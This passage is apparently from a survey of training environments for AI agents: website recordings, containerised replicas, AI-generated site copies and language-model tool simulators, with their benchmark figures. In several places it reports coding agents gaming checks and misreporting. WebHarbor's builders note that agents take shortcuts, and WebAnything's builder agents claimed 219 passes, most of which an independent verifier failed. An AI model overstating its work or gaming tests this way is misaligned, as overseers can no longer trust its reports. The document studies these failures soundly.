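*ToolSandbox*, from Apple, makes tools depend on one another through the state of the environment. For example, a text message fails to send if the phone's mobile service is off, and the agent has to work out that it must first switch it on. The verifier also checks events along the way, using each task's milestones, which the agent must reach, and minefields, which are events that must not happen. It could therefore catch a breach that leaves no trace in the final state.

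In *τ-bench*, only the agent can change the database, but a customer with a broken phone connection has to change some of the phone's settings themselves. *τ²-bench* therefore gives the simulated customer tools too. For example, the agent may have to talk the customer through turning off flight mode and then check that the connection works.

In all of the four benchmarks except *AppWorld*, a language model plays the user, so the conversation varies between runs even though the database responds identically. If the simulated customer doesn't mention the card, an agent may fail even if it made no mistakes.

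### Recording and replaying a website

Recording avoids the need to write or install site software. A browser builds a page by sending requests to a server and assembling the responses, which contain text, images and code. A recorder stores each request with its response, and a replay program later takes the server's place. When the browser sends a request that matches a stored one, the program returns the stored response, and the page looks and behaves as it did when it was recorded.

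The hard part of replaying a recording is matching new requests to recorded ones. A search for jackets might send the request `/search?q=jacket&time=1764930000&session=9f3c`. The next day the browser sends the same search with a new time and session code, so an exact comparison finds no match. The replay program has to ignore `time` and `session` but still compare `q`. If it ignores too little, it misses requests it could have answered, and if it ignores too much, the agent may ask for page two of the results and receive page one.

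Some requests will have no match because the agent clicked on something nobody clicked on during the recording. The program can then show an error, return the closest response it has, or contact the live site, which would bring back the risks the recording was meant to remove.

*World of Bits* used recorded traffic in 2017, but only for simple, small tasks, according to Kar and colleagues. *WARC-Bench* (Srivastava, Li and colleagues, 2025) kept the tasks short but made the pages realistic. It uses recordings of 29 real websites, including GitHub and Google Earth, stored in WARC, a standard format for web archives. If an agent requests something that wasn't recorded, the program shows an error. Tasks such as setting a start date or moving a slider need at most 20 actions each, so an agent has little reason to stray far from the recording. A line of code checks the result, such as whether the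 slider is at 4. The best model in 2025, Claude Sonnet 4, completed 64.8% of the 200 test tasks.

Srivastava and colleagues also tested models on 62 simple sites written by a language model. In the development set, GPT-5 completed 72.7% of the tasks on these sites and 61.7% of the tasks on recordings of real sites. The tasks differed, so the 11-point gap doesn't reflect realism alone, but it is consistent with the suspicion that invented pages are easier. Reinforcement learning on the invented sites still helped a little on the real recordings, raising an already fine-tuned model's score from 48.8% to 52.8%, or about eight more tasks in 200.

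For *Weblica*, Kar and colleagues automated the matching of requests to recorded responses. An agent browses a site while the system records the traffic. The system then replays the session and notes each request that has no match in the recording. It compares these requests with similar recorded ones to find the parts that change between visits, such as session codes, and writes rules to ignore those parts on that site. It generates responses for requests that don't affect the page, such as those that report visits to an analytics service. If a request still has no exact match, the system tries progressively looser matches. Finally, an agent attempts the task with the network cut off, and the system keeps the recording only if the agent succeeds. This produced 15,600 recorded environments, each with a task.

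That last test ensures that every task is solvable, but it also removes tasks that were too hard for the agent that checked them, along with sites that block bots or are hard to record.

Kar and colleagues then trained Qwen3-VL-8B, which WebGym's developers also used, and tested it on three benchmarks of live websites. They compared the recordings with sites written by an AI coding agent.

| Environments used for reinforcement learning | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop | WebTailBench |
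|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 28.6 | 24.1 | 21.8 |
| Recordings only | 35.3 | 35.8 | 30.2 |
| AI-written sites only | 39.2 | 34.2 | 33.5 |

Practice on recordings raised the average success rate on live sites by about 9 points, though some of the gain came from earlier supervised fine-tuning on 51,700 successful trajectories. An agent can evidently learn from copies and do better on the real web, which at least partly answers a question that WebGym left open. Practice on the AI-written sites worked somewhat better overall, even though they look less like the real web, and mixing the two kinds brought no further improvement.

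One likely reason is that a recording has no working database. If the agent cancels order 1042 on a recorded shop, the program can return the stored confirmation, but the order page will still show the order as open unless the recording includes that page after a cancellation. Kar and colleagues turned to AI-written sites partly to cover tasks that change a site's data. *MintAct* (2026) uses both of Weblica's collections, but all 10,000 of its reinforcement learning tasks come from the AI-written sites.

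### Running hundreds of copies

Replicas with a working database are harder to run in parallel, because each rollout needs its own copy. *WEBSERV* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes agents sharing one server, where one agent puts an item in the shopping cart and another finds it there without having chosen it. The second agent's reward then depends partly on what the first one did.

Giving every rollout its own container solves this but makes heavy demands on the disk. Docker stores a site's files in shared layers and copies a whole file into the new container as soon as something in it changes. WebArena's shop has a file of several gigabytes that changes at every start, so each launch writes gigabytes of data that are almost identical to what is already there. Lu and colleagues replaced Docker with Incus, another system for running containers, on a file system that copies only the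 changed blocks within a file. They measured the difference on WebArena's shop:

| Per container | Docker | WebServ |
|---|---|---|
| Launch time | 8.96 s | 1.78 s |
| New storage | 6.78 GiB | 28 MiB |
| Memory | 1.63 GiB | 1.74 GiB |

WebServ launches shops about five times faster than Docker and uses about 1/240 of the storage. For 200 shops, Docker would write about 1,350 GiB and WebServ about 5.5 GiB. Lu and colleagues report that one large machine, with 128 virtual processors and 1,024 GiB of memory, can run more than 200 containers. They measured launches and tested existing models, but did not train an agent at this scale.

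Incus can also copy a running container. A developer could pause a rollout just before a difficult decision, make eight copies, and let the agent try a different action in each. Neither a live website nor a plain recording allows this, because the copy has to include everything the agent has changed so far.

When environments are still slow to launch, a training system can hide the delay by preparing them in advance. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes a queue that prepares environments for upcoming tasks while earlier rollouts are running. The system uses each environment for only one attempt, so a task that has to run again starts in a fresh one.

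### Few, costly, ageing and simplified

Critics' first objection to replicas is that there are too few of them. WebArena has six sites by Kerboua and colleagues' count, and the other self-hosted web benchmarks in their comparison have between one and four. An agent trained on so few may learn the quirks of those particular sites. *WebArena-Pro* raises the number to 20, and some of its sites overlap by design. For example, NextCloud and MyDrive both store files but handle folders and permissions differently, so an agent can't rely on having learned one product. Twenty is still far fewer than WebGym's 127,645 live websites. Recordings come much closer to that number, at least for tasks that only require reading and searching.

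Kerboua and colleagues also question how exact resets have been in practice. Zhou and colleagues supplied scripts for resetting WebArena, but argued that many tasks only read data and need no reset. According to *WebArena-Pro*, WebArena and two benchmarks built on the same approach keep their state from one task to the next, so an agent's mistake in one task can spoil a later one. *WebArena-Pro* restores the starting data before every task. This is a fault in how people have used replicas, and developers can fix it, though launching will take somewhat longer.

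Labour is a harder problem. *AppWorld* took about 60,000 lines of code for its nine apps and another 40,000 for its tasks and tests. Builders can avoid much of this work by using open-source software for a shop or a forum, but they still have to write tasks and verifiers. Kerboua and colleagues had a language model filter out tasks that looked impossible or trivial, and people made the final decision on each one. Recording a site takes less work than building one, but Srivastava and colleagues still wrote the tasks and checks for their real sites by hand.

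Copies also age, in two ways. First, a replica may stop working when something it depends on disappears. *Web$hell* (2026) reports results on only 789 of the 812 tasks in WebArena-Verified, a corrected edition of the benchmark, because the Wikipedia data for the other 23 could no longer be downloaded. That is a loss of under 3% three years after WebArena's release, compared with 47% of Mind2Web's tasks on live sites in about two years. Storing every file with the benchmark would have prevented the WebArena loss. Second, a replica becomes outdated as the original site changes, which is harder to avoid. A frozen copy of GitLab still works, but it resembles the current GitLab less each year, and an agent's score on the copy will not reflect the difference.

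Replicas are simpler than their originals, and their builders mostly admit it. Kerboua and colleagues model each site on a well-known service but claim only that the workflow is similar, not the data or features. REAL doesn't require agents to log in or solve CAPTCHAs. An agent could therefore do well on these benchmarks and still fail on a real site when it meets a cookie banner or a blocked page. The gains from Weblica's recordings show that training on an incomplete copy can still be useful, but not that a high score on a copy predicts a high score on the original. Establishing that would require testing agents on both.

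### Who builds environments, and how they connect

University groups built most of the early replicas, but companies now do much of the work. REAL comes from AGI Inc, *WARC-Bench* from Uniphore, *Weblica* from Apple, and much of *WEBSERV* from researchers at Amazon. *NorthCUA* runs its rollouts on E2B, a company that rents out isolated computers for agents.

AI laboratories also buy environments. In September 2025, TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley bets big on 'environments' to train AI agents* reported that start-ups such as Mechanize were building them for sale and that data-labelling companies such as Surge and Mercor were moving into the business. It cited The Information's report that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. This is weaker evidence than a signed contract would be, but it suggests that laboratories find the cost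 of hand-built environments acceptable. The commercial market also means that some of the best replicas may be private, in which case outside researchers can't check how realistic they are.

Because so many groups build environments, training programs need a common interface to them. Most use a convention that OpenAI's Gym made popular in 2016. The program calls `reset()` to restore the starting state and receive the first observation. It then calls `step(action)` repeatedly, and each call returns the next observation, the reward, and whether the attempt is over. ServiceNow's BrowserGym applies this convention to web browsers. REAL and *WARC-Bench* build on BrowserGym, and *WebArena-Pro* follows its action format.

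OpenEnv, which Meta and Hugging Face released in October 2025, extends the idea to environments of any kind. Each environment runs in its own container and accepts the same few commands over a network, so a laboratory can replace a recorded shop with a database-backed replica without rewriting its training program. Developers can also publish their environments in a shared online collection. The shared commands don't specify what `reset()` restores or how strictly the verifier checks, so a buyer still has to test both for each environment.

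## The case for environments that AI models write as code

The main cost of a hand-built replica is the labour of writing it, and AI models can now do most of that work. The result is still an ordinary program with an ordinary database. For the shop in the earlier example, a model might write a function like this:

```python
def cancel_order(order_id, refund, restock):
    order = orders[order_id]
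    if order.shipped or order.status == "cancelled":
        return {"error": "This order cannot be cancelled."}
    order.status = "cancelled"
    refunds.add(order_id, order.total, to=refund)
    if restock:
        stock[order.item] += 1
    return {"order_id": order_id, "status": "cancelled", "refunded": order.total}
```

After this function runs, the database lists order 1042 as cancelled. Every page or tool that reads the database will show that status, however many steps later the agent checks. A reset only has to restore the original database. Rollouts also take little compute, because no language model has to run when the agent makes a call.

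The function also has no rule for orders with a return in progress, which Shopify would refuse to cancel. The program repeats this mistake every time, so an agent could practise here a thousand times and never encounter that refusal. But a developer who notices the gap can fix it once for all later rollouts. The case for generated environments therefore depends on how cheaply models can write them and how reliably anyone can find the mistakes.

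### Recreating a site from screenshots

*Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* presents VeriEnv, a system that gives a coding agent screenshots of a real website. The coding agent, a language model that can write and run programs (here GPT-5.2), writes the site's pages and server code, a database, and scripts that start and reset the site. It then opens the result in a browser, looks for functions that don't work, and repairs them.

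The coding agent also writes a Python interface for querying the site's data without going through its pages. Only the verifier uses this interface. One task on a copy of an apartment-rental site is to find the cheapest listing in Columbus, Ohio, and its monthly price. A language model writes the task together with a short program that calls `search_listings(q='Columbus, OH', sort='price_asc', limit=1)`. If the call fails, the task is invalid. Otherwise, the name and price it returns become the stored answer, so no language model has to judge an agent's attempt at the task.

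VeriEnv built 149 sites this way, with about 50 tasks for each. A site took 83.5 minutes and cost $3.60 on average, including debugging and writing the tasks. Four graduate students tested a sample and found that navigation and forms always worked, filters worked 88% of the time and search worked 81% of the time. They rated the sites' appearance 4.7 out of 5.

The verifiers did worse, giving correct verdicts in only 76% of cases. The most common cause of errors was a reset that filled the database with different random data, so the stored answer no longer matched the site. The developers say rerunning the validation program reliably detects and fixes this. The 76% is a rough figure because each student looked at only 15 cases, but the errors show that a perfectly repeatable verdict can still be wrong.

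In an analysis of 136 attempts to copy websites, 39 copies never worked, most often because the coding agent left out a script to start the server or because task generation failed. Sites that serve video or PDF files were especially hard to copy, although a placeholder file can keep the rest of such a site usable.

### WebAnything: collecting evidence before building

A screenshot shows what a page looks like but not what its buttons do. Xie, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *WebAnything*, start instead with a real web address and an agent that explores the site and records three kinds of evidence:

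- the structure and appearance of each page, including the exact position of its elements
- the fonts, images and other files that the page uses
- the effects of actions, each stored as a triple (oₜ, aₜ, oₜ₊₁) of what the browser showed before the action, the action, and what it showed afterwards

The triples are the main advance over screenshots. A page has the same web address whether its menu is open or closed, but the system stores these as separate states linked by the click that opens the menu, and the copy has to reproduce that link.

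The same agent then writes the local site to meet a contract, which lists the pages and workflows the copy must support and the outcomes a check can confirm. When the agent considers the copy finished, it runs its own checks, and the system freezes that version.

An independent verifier, a language model working in a separate context, now opens the frozen site in a browser. It tries the pages, controls and workflows, checks that changes persist and that resets work, and compares the results with the recorded evidence. It cannot edit the code, so it cannot repair faults in the version it is testing.

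If a check fails and the recordings show what should have happened, the builder receives the action, the expected result and the actual result, and repairs the code. In a copy of the design tool Figma, for example, the box for writing a comment was in the wrong place. The recordings showed where it belonged, so the builder could correct it. If the recordings do not show what should have happened, the system goes back to the real site and captures the missing behaviour. In both cases, it then freezes the new version and repeats the checks.

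By October 2026, WebAnything had produced copies of 244 websites, including Amazon, GitHub and the US postal service. Agents had completed 12,984 tasks on them, and an evaluator had accepted each result. These tasks are therefore solvable, but tasks that the agents could not complete are missing. One of the two sets of tasks contains 6,172, of which only about 27% involve changing the site's data, according to automatic labels.

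The count of 244 includes every site whose home page loads. This is a weak test, since two of those pages, for Cohere and United Airlines, were blank. Of the 85 sites with earlier records, 59 passed verification, 15 were blocked by the real site, six failed and five had no report. Xie and colleagues do not calculate a success rate because the standards changed over time.

They could determine at least part of the cost of running the models for 84 of the 85 sites, with a mean of $2.63 per site and a median of $1.60. These figures are lower bounds because they leave out some model calls and the cost of running browsers. Independent verification accounted for about a third of the recorded cost. The models read 11.2 billion tokens, or word fragments, but 95% of these were repeats from earlier calls, which providers usually bill at a steep discount. Without that discount, the site copies would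 have cost far more.

### A better likeness with fewer working functions

People still help build the 15 sites in AIMING Lab's *WebHarbor*, which aims to copy the websites used in WebVoyager and then many more. A coding agent collects each real site's structure, images and catalogue and writes the copy. Human reviewers then check the copy's appearance, functions and data. AIMING Lab considers this review essential because coding agents take shortcuts, such as using placeholder images or producing pages that pass automated checks but break in real use.

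The builders choose the copy's features based on the site's tasks, and they add more features when agents have mastered those tasks. AIMING Lab's *Contributor Guide* also includes a phase for making a site harder to exploit, in which the builder removes answers that leak onto the wrong pages and adds similar items as distractors.

Xie and colleagues compared their copies of five sites with WebHarbor's copies of the same sites. They measured likeness on 14 page states and tested functions with the internet disconnected.

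| Measure | WebAnything | WebHarbor |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel similarity to the original | 0.924 | 0.808 |
| Structural similarity of the images | 0.790 | 0.626 |
| Overlap of the words on the page | 0.854 | 0.262 |
| Pages that people judged closer to the original | 12 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Planned function tests passed | 19 of 30 (63.3%) | 23 of 30 (76.7%) |
| Tests passed, of those that could run | 19 of 20 | 23 of 23 |

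WebAnything clearly produced the closer copies, and the three people who compared the pages did not know which system had made each one. The word-overlap figures are less reliable because the researchers extracted the original's text with JavaScript off and the copies' text with it on. The saved originals of two sites, Apple and ESPN, also displayed incorrectly. Without those sites, WebAnything's lead in structural similarity shrinks, with scores of 0.805 against 0.689.

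WebHarbor's lead in working functions is only four tests out of 30, which could be due to chance. Almost every test that could run succeeded in both systems, so the copies' failures came mostly from missing or blocked functions rather than wrong results. A system that builds whatever the tasks need is less likely to leave out an important function.

For training, the missing functions are a more serious defect than wrong colors, which don't stop an agent from learning to use a simulated shop. If the shop has no working cancel button, the agent cannot learn to cancel an order there.

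The same researchers also ran 33 function tests on five sites that VeriEnv had copied. WebAnything's copies passed 29 and VeriEnv's passed 21. But some of WebAnything's copies came from older directories and not from the pipeline described above, so the result is weak evidence of which method is better.

### Inventing a site instead of copying one

An agent that will work on thousands of shops may not need a copy of any particular one. *InfiniteWeb* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) generates new websites from a short description, such as "online bookstore website", and a picture of an unrelated real site to set the visual style. It takes both from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

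Their system writes the tasks first. If one task is to find and buy a laptop under $500, the site needs products, a cart and orders, along with pages for search, product details and checkout. From these needs, the system derives one set of data formats and functions that every page must use. This prevents a common fault in generated sites, where separately written pages store the cart in incompatible ways.

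Next, the model writes the code and its tests from the same data. If the catalogue has two products under $50, a test checks that a search for products under $50 returns exactly those two. When a test fails, the model receives the expected and actual results and corrects the code. On WebGen-Bench, in which an agent tries out the functions of 101 generated websites, InfiniteWeb scored 85.6%, compared with 80.6% without the test loop. The general-purpose coding agents Codex and Claude Code, given the same descriptions and pictures, scored 81.2% and 74.3%.

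Zhang and colleagues test only what the tasks require. They argue that faults elsewhere on the site do not affect training, because agents use only the parts that their tasks involve. This is plausible for an agent that imitates successful trajectories, but an agent in reinforcement learning explores and will press untested buttons.

The generated verifiers give partial credit. For a purchase, the site might record whether the agent searched, viewed a product, put it in the cart and checked out. This helps reinforcement learning, because the model learns nothing from a group of attempts with identical scores. Zhang and colleagues had a model attempt 4,000 tasks four times each. With partial credit, the four scores differed on 767 tasks, compared with 174 when each attempt could only pass or fail. But these checkpoints can favour the route they were written for. An agent that found the product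 through a category menu might lose the credit for searching.

The costs of the three automatic systems are similar:

| System | Starting point | Model cost per site | Time per site |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriEnv | Screenshots of a real site | $3.60 (mean) | 83.5 minutes (mean) |
| WebAnything | Exploration of a real site | $2.63 (mean of 84 sites, incomplete) | not reported |
| InfiniteWeb | A description and a picture | $1.93 (mean) | 20 minutes (median) |

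According to Zhang and colleagues, the 369 tasks in OSWorld, a hand-built benchmark of desktop computer use, took about 1,800 hours of human work. Their own system generated 600 websites in about two hours by running many jobs in parallel. Even if half of those sites were useless, the system would save a great deal of labour.

The quality of the tasks is harder to establish. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small model trained to operate computers, completed 7.4% of InfiniteWeb's tasks and 24.5% of OSWorld's. Zhang and colleagues interpret the lower score as a sign that their tasks are more difficult, but broken pages and impossible requests would also lower it.

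*WebArena-Infinity* (Zhou, 2026) reports a similar pattern. The project generated ten environments and 1,260 tasks from documents such as user manuals, and agents succeeded less often on these tasks than on hand-built benchmarks. Manuals are useful to builders because they may state rules that screenshots would not show.

Fan, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe the ten offline sites in *WebFactory* as faithful replicas of real ones, though a language model helps to write the layouts, workflows and content. The sites open with the agent already logged in, and they have no CAPTCHAs. Because the builders have all the code and data, they can give the model that writes tasks a map of the site and its stored records. In a test with 80 tasks per condition, 86.3% of the model's tasks were feasible when it had both, compared with 31.3% when it had neither.

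*AutoWebWorld* starts from an explicit list of states, actions and transition rules, which coding agents then turn into a website. A program can check every step of an attempt against the rules, and a task is complete when the agent reaches a goal state. The project produced more than 11,663 verified trajectories on 29 sites this way. The transition function P(s′ | s, a) is fully known only because the rules were chosen in advance, and a real shop's rules may be quite different.

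### Echoverse: giving up some realism for control

The strongest argument for invented sites is that much of the work people want to hand over happens behind a login, in email, banking, health records and company software that outsiders cannot copy. *Echoverse* (Pandya, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research project, includes ten invented applications of this kind, such as EchoBank, an online bank, and EchoStay, a holiday rental site. It also includes two collections of small sites that each drill a single skill, such as using date pickers. The researchers give up "a little surface realism" in exchange for fixed data, a date that never changes, and a database that they can inspect.

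They focus on what they call depth. An environment is deep if the agent can complete every workflow that its tasks require and each one is recorded precisely in the database. For instance, cancelling a meeting has to remove it from both people's calendars. EchoBank needs everything that its transfers, bill payments and disputes involve, but not every feature of a real bank. A booking site where nobody can set the number of guests is shallow, however many pages it has.

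The definition is useful because a program can test it. Before writing any code, the system turns the planned workflows into specific claims about the site's pages, data and behaviour. Separate agents build the site, test the claims, group the failures by cause and make repairs. Task writing begins only when at least 95% of the claims hold and no serious fault remains. EchoStay has about 87 routes (distinct addresses that the site responds to) and 23 database tables.

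For a task that changes data, the verifier lists every difference between the database before and after the attempt, and a language model compares this list with the expected change. The model isn't given the screenshots or the agent's own account, so an agent gains nothing by claiming success. But the verifier allows extra changes. This is reasonable when an agent stars an email while marking it as read, but it could also pass an agent that made the right transfer and then a second one to somebody else.

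Pandya and colleagues found that their own environments had serious faults even after this process. On EchoStay, agents could not reliably operate the control for the number of guests, which people would find easy to use. Only 48% of the affected bookings could be completed, and a repair raised this to 78%. On EchoForum, a discussion site, agents solved none of a group of 37 tasks at first, but solved 36 after the builders fixed the pages and made them load faster. On EchoChat, the verifier no longer matched the data, and correcting it raised the share of tasks it could grade from 34% to 99%.

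Without these repairs, a developer would have blamed the agent for most of the failures. The project therefore checks failed attempts for environment faults before training on those attempts. It also forbids repairs that make a task easier, because that would otherwise be the simplest way to raise the success rate.

### From a list of tools to a working environment

Environments for tool calls need no pages, so models can generate them in larger numbers. *Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling* (2025), from Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, describes a pipeline called AgentScaler. It starts from descriptions of more than 30,000 APIs, many of them from ToolBench, and goes through these steps:

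1. **Grouping.** A program links tools with similar inputs and outputs, and then looks for clusters. `cancel_order`, `get_order` and `check_stock` would end up in one cluster, which becomes an environment. There are more than 1,000 of these.
2. **Database schema.** A language model reads the parameters of all the tools in a cluster and designs tables to support them. A tool that takes an `order_id` implies a table of orders, and `restock` implies a table of stock levels.
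3. **Functions.** The model writes each tool as Python code that reads or changes those tables.
4. **Tasks.** The system fills the database and follows links between tools to choose a plausible sequence, such as finding an order, checking its status and cancelling it. It runs the sequence and saves the resulting database. A model then writes a customer's request that the sequence would satisfy.
5. **Validation.** An agent attempts the task in conversation with a simulated customer. The system keeps the trajectory for training only if the final database matches the saved one. If the task only reads data, the agent's calls have to match the expected calls instead.

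The method guarantees that each task has at least one solution, because the system has already carried one out. But the expected result comes from the same functions that the agent uses. If `cancel_order` fails to return the jacket to stock, the saved database will contain the same error, and the verifier will pass the attempt. VeriEnv has this weakness too, since its stored answers come from the copied site's own code. Both systems can show that an environment is internally consistent, but not that it behaves like the real one.

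*EnvScaler* (2026) adds a check before writing tasks. One language model calls the new tools with both valid and invalid requests, and another inspects the code, the reply and the change in state to judge whether the tool worked properly. This can catch errors that common sense reveals, such as the missing jacket, but not violations of a rule specific to one company.

*AutoForge* (2025) also works from tool descriptions, but focuses on harder tasks and on reinforcement learning. The simulated customer may give wrong information and cause an agent to fail even when it acts correctly, so the training method is designed to keep such failures from counting against the agent.

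*Agent World Model* (2026) generates environments without using real tool descriptions. A language model invents an everyday scenario, writes tasks for it, then creates the database and tools the tasks need. The pipeline produced 1,000 environments with an average of 35 tools each. It can cover situations that have no public API, but it has no outside source for correcting errors in how the model simulates such services.

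The two approaches are similar to copying and inventing websites, although AgentScaler's tools are imperfect copies. This is because an API's description usually gives the names and types of its inputs but may omit how it behaves, such as what happens when a customer asks for a refund twice.

Comparing a simulated tool with the real one can reveal such omissions. As described earlier, *MCP-Persona* tested its simulated tools against recordings from Lark. The failed calls are especially useful because generated functions are most likely to lack the rules for refusing a request. But 50 recordings for 14 tools average fewer than four per tool, so the test can expose large errors but cannot confirm every rule.

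### What independent checks find

Coding agents are poor judges of their own work. WebAnything's records include 229 pairs of reports, each with one from the builder and one from the independent verifier. In 219 of them, the builder had reported that its site passed. The independent verifier's results for those 219 were:

| Result | Reports | Share, % |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 56 | 25.6 |
| Failed | 139 | 63.5 |
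| Blocked by the real site | 24 | 11.0 |

Xie and colleagues found specific evidence of a defect in 39 of the 139 failures, on 22 sites. The other 100 may reflect real defects, stricter criteria or changed conditions. The 39 are an imperfect count of the builders' mistakes, because the builder's and verifier's reports did not always cover the same version of the site or the same checks. Only one case, a copy of a site called Stashmedia, meets the strictest standard. The builder had reported no broken images and no requests to outside servers on 25 routes, but the verifier found both on three of them.

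In another case, the builder of a copy of the website of ACCA, a professional body for accountants, reported that 334 controls worked and 11 pages looked right. The verifier tested 336 controls and found 11 that did not work because a cookie banner covered them. It also checked the appearance of 12 pages and passed seven.

These records support AIMING Lab's complaint that coding agents produce work that passes their own tests and then breaks. They do not show that a human must do the checking, since the independent verifier was also a language model. But the builder and the verifier mostly ran on the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so they may miss the same errors. Running the verifier in a separate context keeps out the builder's assumptions about a particular site, but not assumptions that come from the model's training.

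Faults also have to be repaired once they are found. The records contain 1,007 reported issues. Xie and colleagues examined 49 of them individually and confirmed 18 repairs, on six sites. In a copy of the travel site Ctrip, for example, the system fixed the rejection of invalid logins, destination search, the favourites list, draft bookings and the reset. Most of the other issues have not been examined, so nobody knows what share of the known faults the system repaired.

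### Rules that no browser can show

Some of a website's behaviour is not visible in the browser until a particular situation arises. For example, an agent could explore a Shopify shop for weeks without encountering Shopify's rules about returns in progress or deactivated locations.

Safety rules widen this gap. WebAnything prohibits payments, posts, deletions and changes to real accounts by default, and VeriEnv leaves payment and authentication out of its Python interface. These limits are sensible, but they mean that the builder has the least evidence about the irreversible actions for which developers most want a safe copy. WebAnything can return to the real site when it needs more evidence, but it cannot cancel a real customer's order to observe the result.

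A builder can find some of the missing rules elsewhere. Shopify's documentation lists the errors that its cancellation call can return, and a company that commissions a copy of its own software can supply the source code. Installing real software, as *WebArena* does, provides the rules that the software contains. Without such a source, the model has to guess from its general knowledge of shops, and a verifier that has only the same browser evidence cannot check whether the guess is right. The guess may well be reasonable, though, and an agent that learns to read error messages may not need to encounter every error during training.

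### Upkeep and copyright

Generated copies go out of date, as hand-built ones do. In October 2026, Xie and colleagues tried to compare copies of five sites with the current live pages. They had chosen 12 page states in advance but could get a valid live reference for only four, because the others blocked access or required a login. Three of the four displayed properly in both copies. The copies from WebAnything's collection had a pixel similarity to the live site of 0.70 on the Coursera pages and 0.64 on the Weather.com home page. These copies came from older directories, and the live weather page showed Hong Kong while the copy showed New York, so age explains only part of the difference.

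Rebuilding a site is cheaper than repairing it by hand. At $3.60 each, VeriEnv could recreate all 149 of its sites for about $540. But a new copy has different data, so the tasks and stored answers must also change, and scores from before and after are no longer strictly comparable. None of these projects reports a tested way to detect changes in the original site, which Xie and colleagues list as future work. Invented sites have no original to keep up with, though their designs may still become dated.

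Copyright is a clearer reason to prefer invented sites. A close copy of a real site reproduces the company's text, images, fonts and logo, and a closer copy is likely to contain more protected material. Xie and colleagues warn that public access to a page does not imply permission to copy or redistribute it. They recommend that future releases prioritise the method for building the copies and decide site by site whether to share the copies themselves. VeriEnv's developers advise others to clone only sites whose owners have agreed, or to use their own templates.

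If builders follow that advice, the number of sites a system can copy may matter less than the number its users can legally share. A benchmark that other researchers cannot download loses much of its value, because they cannot repeat the test. Echoverse avoids part of the problem by naming its applications after the kind of work they involve rather than after a product, and Microsoft has released four of its environments. However, EchoStay's listings and reviews come from InsideAirbnb, a public dataset of real rental listings, so an invented site can still contain other people's content.

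## The case for a language model as the environment

Developers have to build a replica or generate a program for each site or set of tools before an agent can practise on it, whereas a language-model simulator needs only a description of the system. Given the documentation for a cancellation call, the simulator can confirm a refund, reject a request that lacks an order number, or refuse because a return is in progress, without anyone having programmed these replies. To add a calendar, the developer adds the calendar's documentation. Supporters claim that a model can imitate any documented system this way, without new code.

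Ruan, Dong and colleagues applied the idea to safety testing in 2023 with ToolEmu, a system in which a language model emulates an agent's tools so that researchers can look for risky behaviour. An agent that deletes the wrong files in such a sandbox harms nobody, and a tester can create a dangerous situation just by describing it. The obvious weakness is that the emulator might give a reply that the real tool never would, and the agent might do something harmful only because of that reply. People therefore have to check whether the failures could happen with real tools.

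### StableToolBench: imitation as a last resort

After finding that more than half of the calls to ToolBench's APIs failed, Guo and colleagues put a virtual server between the agent and the APIs. It handles each call like this:

```python
def answer(api, arguments):
    if (api, arguments) in cache:
        return cache[api, arguments]
    response = call_real_api(api, arguments)
    if response.failed:
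        examples = real_calls(api, limit=5)
        response = imitate(documentation[api], examples, arguments)
    cache[api, arguments] = response
    return response
```

The first step improves stability because a repeated call gets the same answer. It also helps scalability because a stored answer is quick and free. The second step adds realism by giving the agent the API's real response if the API still works. In the third step, GPT-4 Turbo writes a plausible response from the documentation and up to five recorded calls. This keeps thousands of APIs usable after their developers have abandoned them, which helps both stability and scalability. The last step saves the simulated response permanently.

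By February 2024 the cache held about 165,000 responses. When Guo and colleagues reran four agents whose earlier calls were already in the cache, it covered about 97% of their calls. It covered between 76% and 91% for four newer agents. With only the responses that came with ToolBench, it covered about 12% for all eight. The cache works well mainly because similar agents have already attempted the same tasks, so it would help much less in training, where an agent keeps meeting new tasks.

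The cache can also return outdated answers when a tool changes something, because it looks up answers by the API and its arguments and ignores the state. If an agent checks order 1042, cancels it and checks again, the second check returns the stored answer from before the cancellation. This does no harm when the tool converts currencies or finds recipes, but it makes the server unsuitable for simulating a shop.

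Guo and colleagues showed three people real and simulated responses from 70 APIs and asked which were more realistic. The judges often called it a tie, but when they chose one, they picked the simulated response slightly more often. A person also compared 50 simulated responses with the documentation and found 90% of them reasonable. Neither test checked whether the content was true. The researchers argue that it doesn't need to be, because a simulated weather service has to give a believable temperature but not today's actual temperature.

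Using GPT-4 Turbo as the simulator introduced a new source of instability, because its provider can change the model. Across two versions of the model and two randomness settings, each agent's average score varied by 1.3 to 4.1 points. Some of that variation comes from the agents and the judge, but a developer who compares two agents months apart could still mistake the effect of a simulator update for an improvement in the agent.

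### MirrorAPI: learning from recorded responses

A model that the developers own solves this problem, since nobody else can update it. In 2024 Guo and colleagues thought open models were too weak for the job. A year later they trained one, MirrorAPI, from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is small enough to run on a single graphics card.

The researchers began with the APIs on RapidAPI that still worked. For each one, a language model generated realistic scenarios and 200 calls to fit them. The researchers sent the calls and kept the successful responses, along with about 10,000 failures caused by missing or incorrect parameters. GPT-4o then removed responses that contradicted the documentation and wrote extra examples modelled on the real ones. This left 95,272 request-response pairs from 7,437 APIs for training. For about 44,000 of them, OpenAI's o1-preview also wrote an explanation of how the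 API might have produced the response. Training on these explanations made the simulator slightly better, even though it answers more accurately when it doesn't write an explanation first.

The filtering makes the training data cleaner but less realistic. Some real APIs contradict their documentation, and an agent will have to handle them, but MirrorAPI's training data includes few such cases.

Guo and colleagues measured accuracy mainly with BLEU, a score from machine translation:

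BLEU = 100 × B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of single words in the simulated response that also occur in the real one, p₂ is the same share for two-word sequences, and so on up to four-word sequences. B penalizes short responses. It equals 1 if the simulated response is at least as long as the real one, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r is the length of the real response and c is the length of the simulated one. A response of 40 different words with one wrong word in the middle scores about 93.

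| Test calls | MirrorAPI | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar APIs with many training examples | 74.2 | 10.0 |
| Familiar APIs with a medium number | 80.0 | 12.4 |
| Familiar APIs with few | 86.3 | 14.8 |
| Unfamiliar APIs, successful calls | 35.6 | 13.4 |
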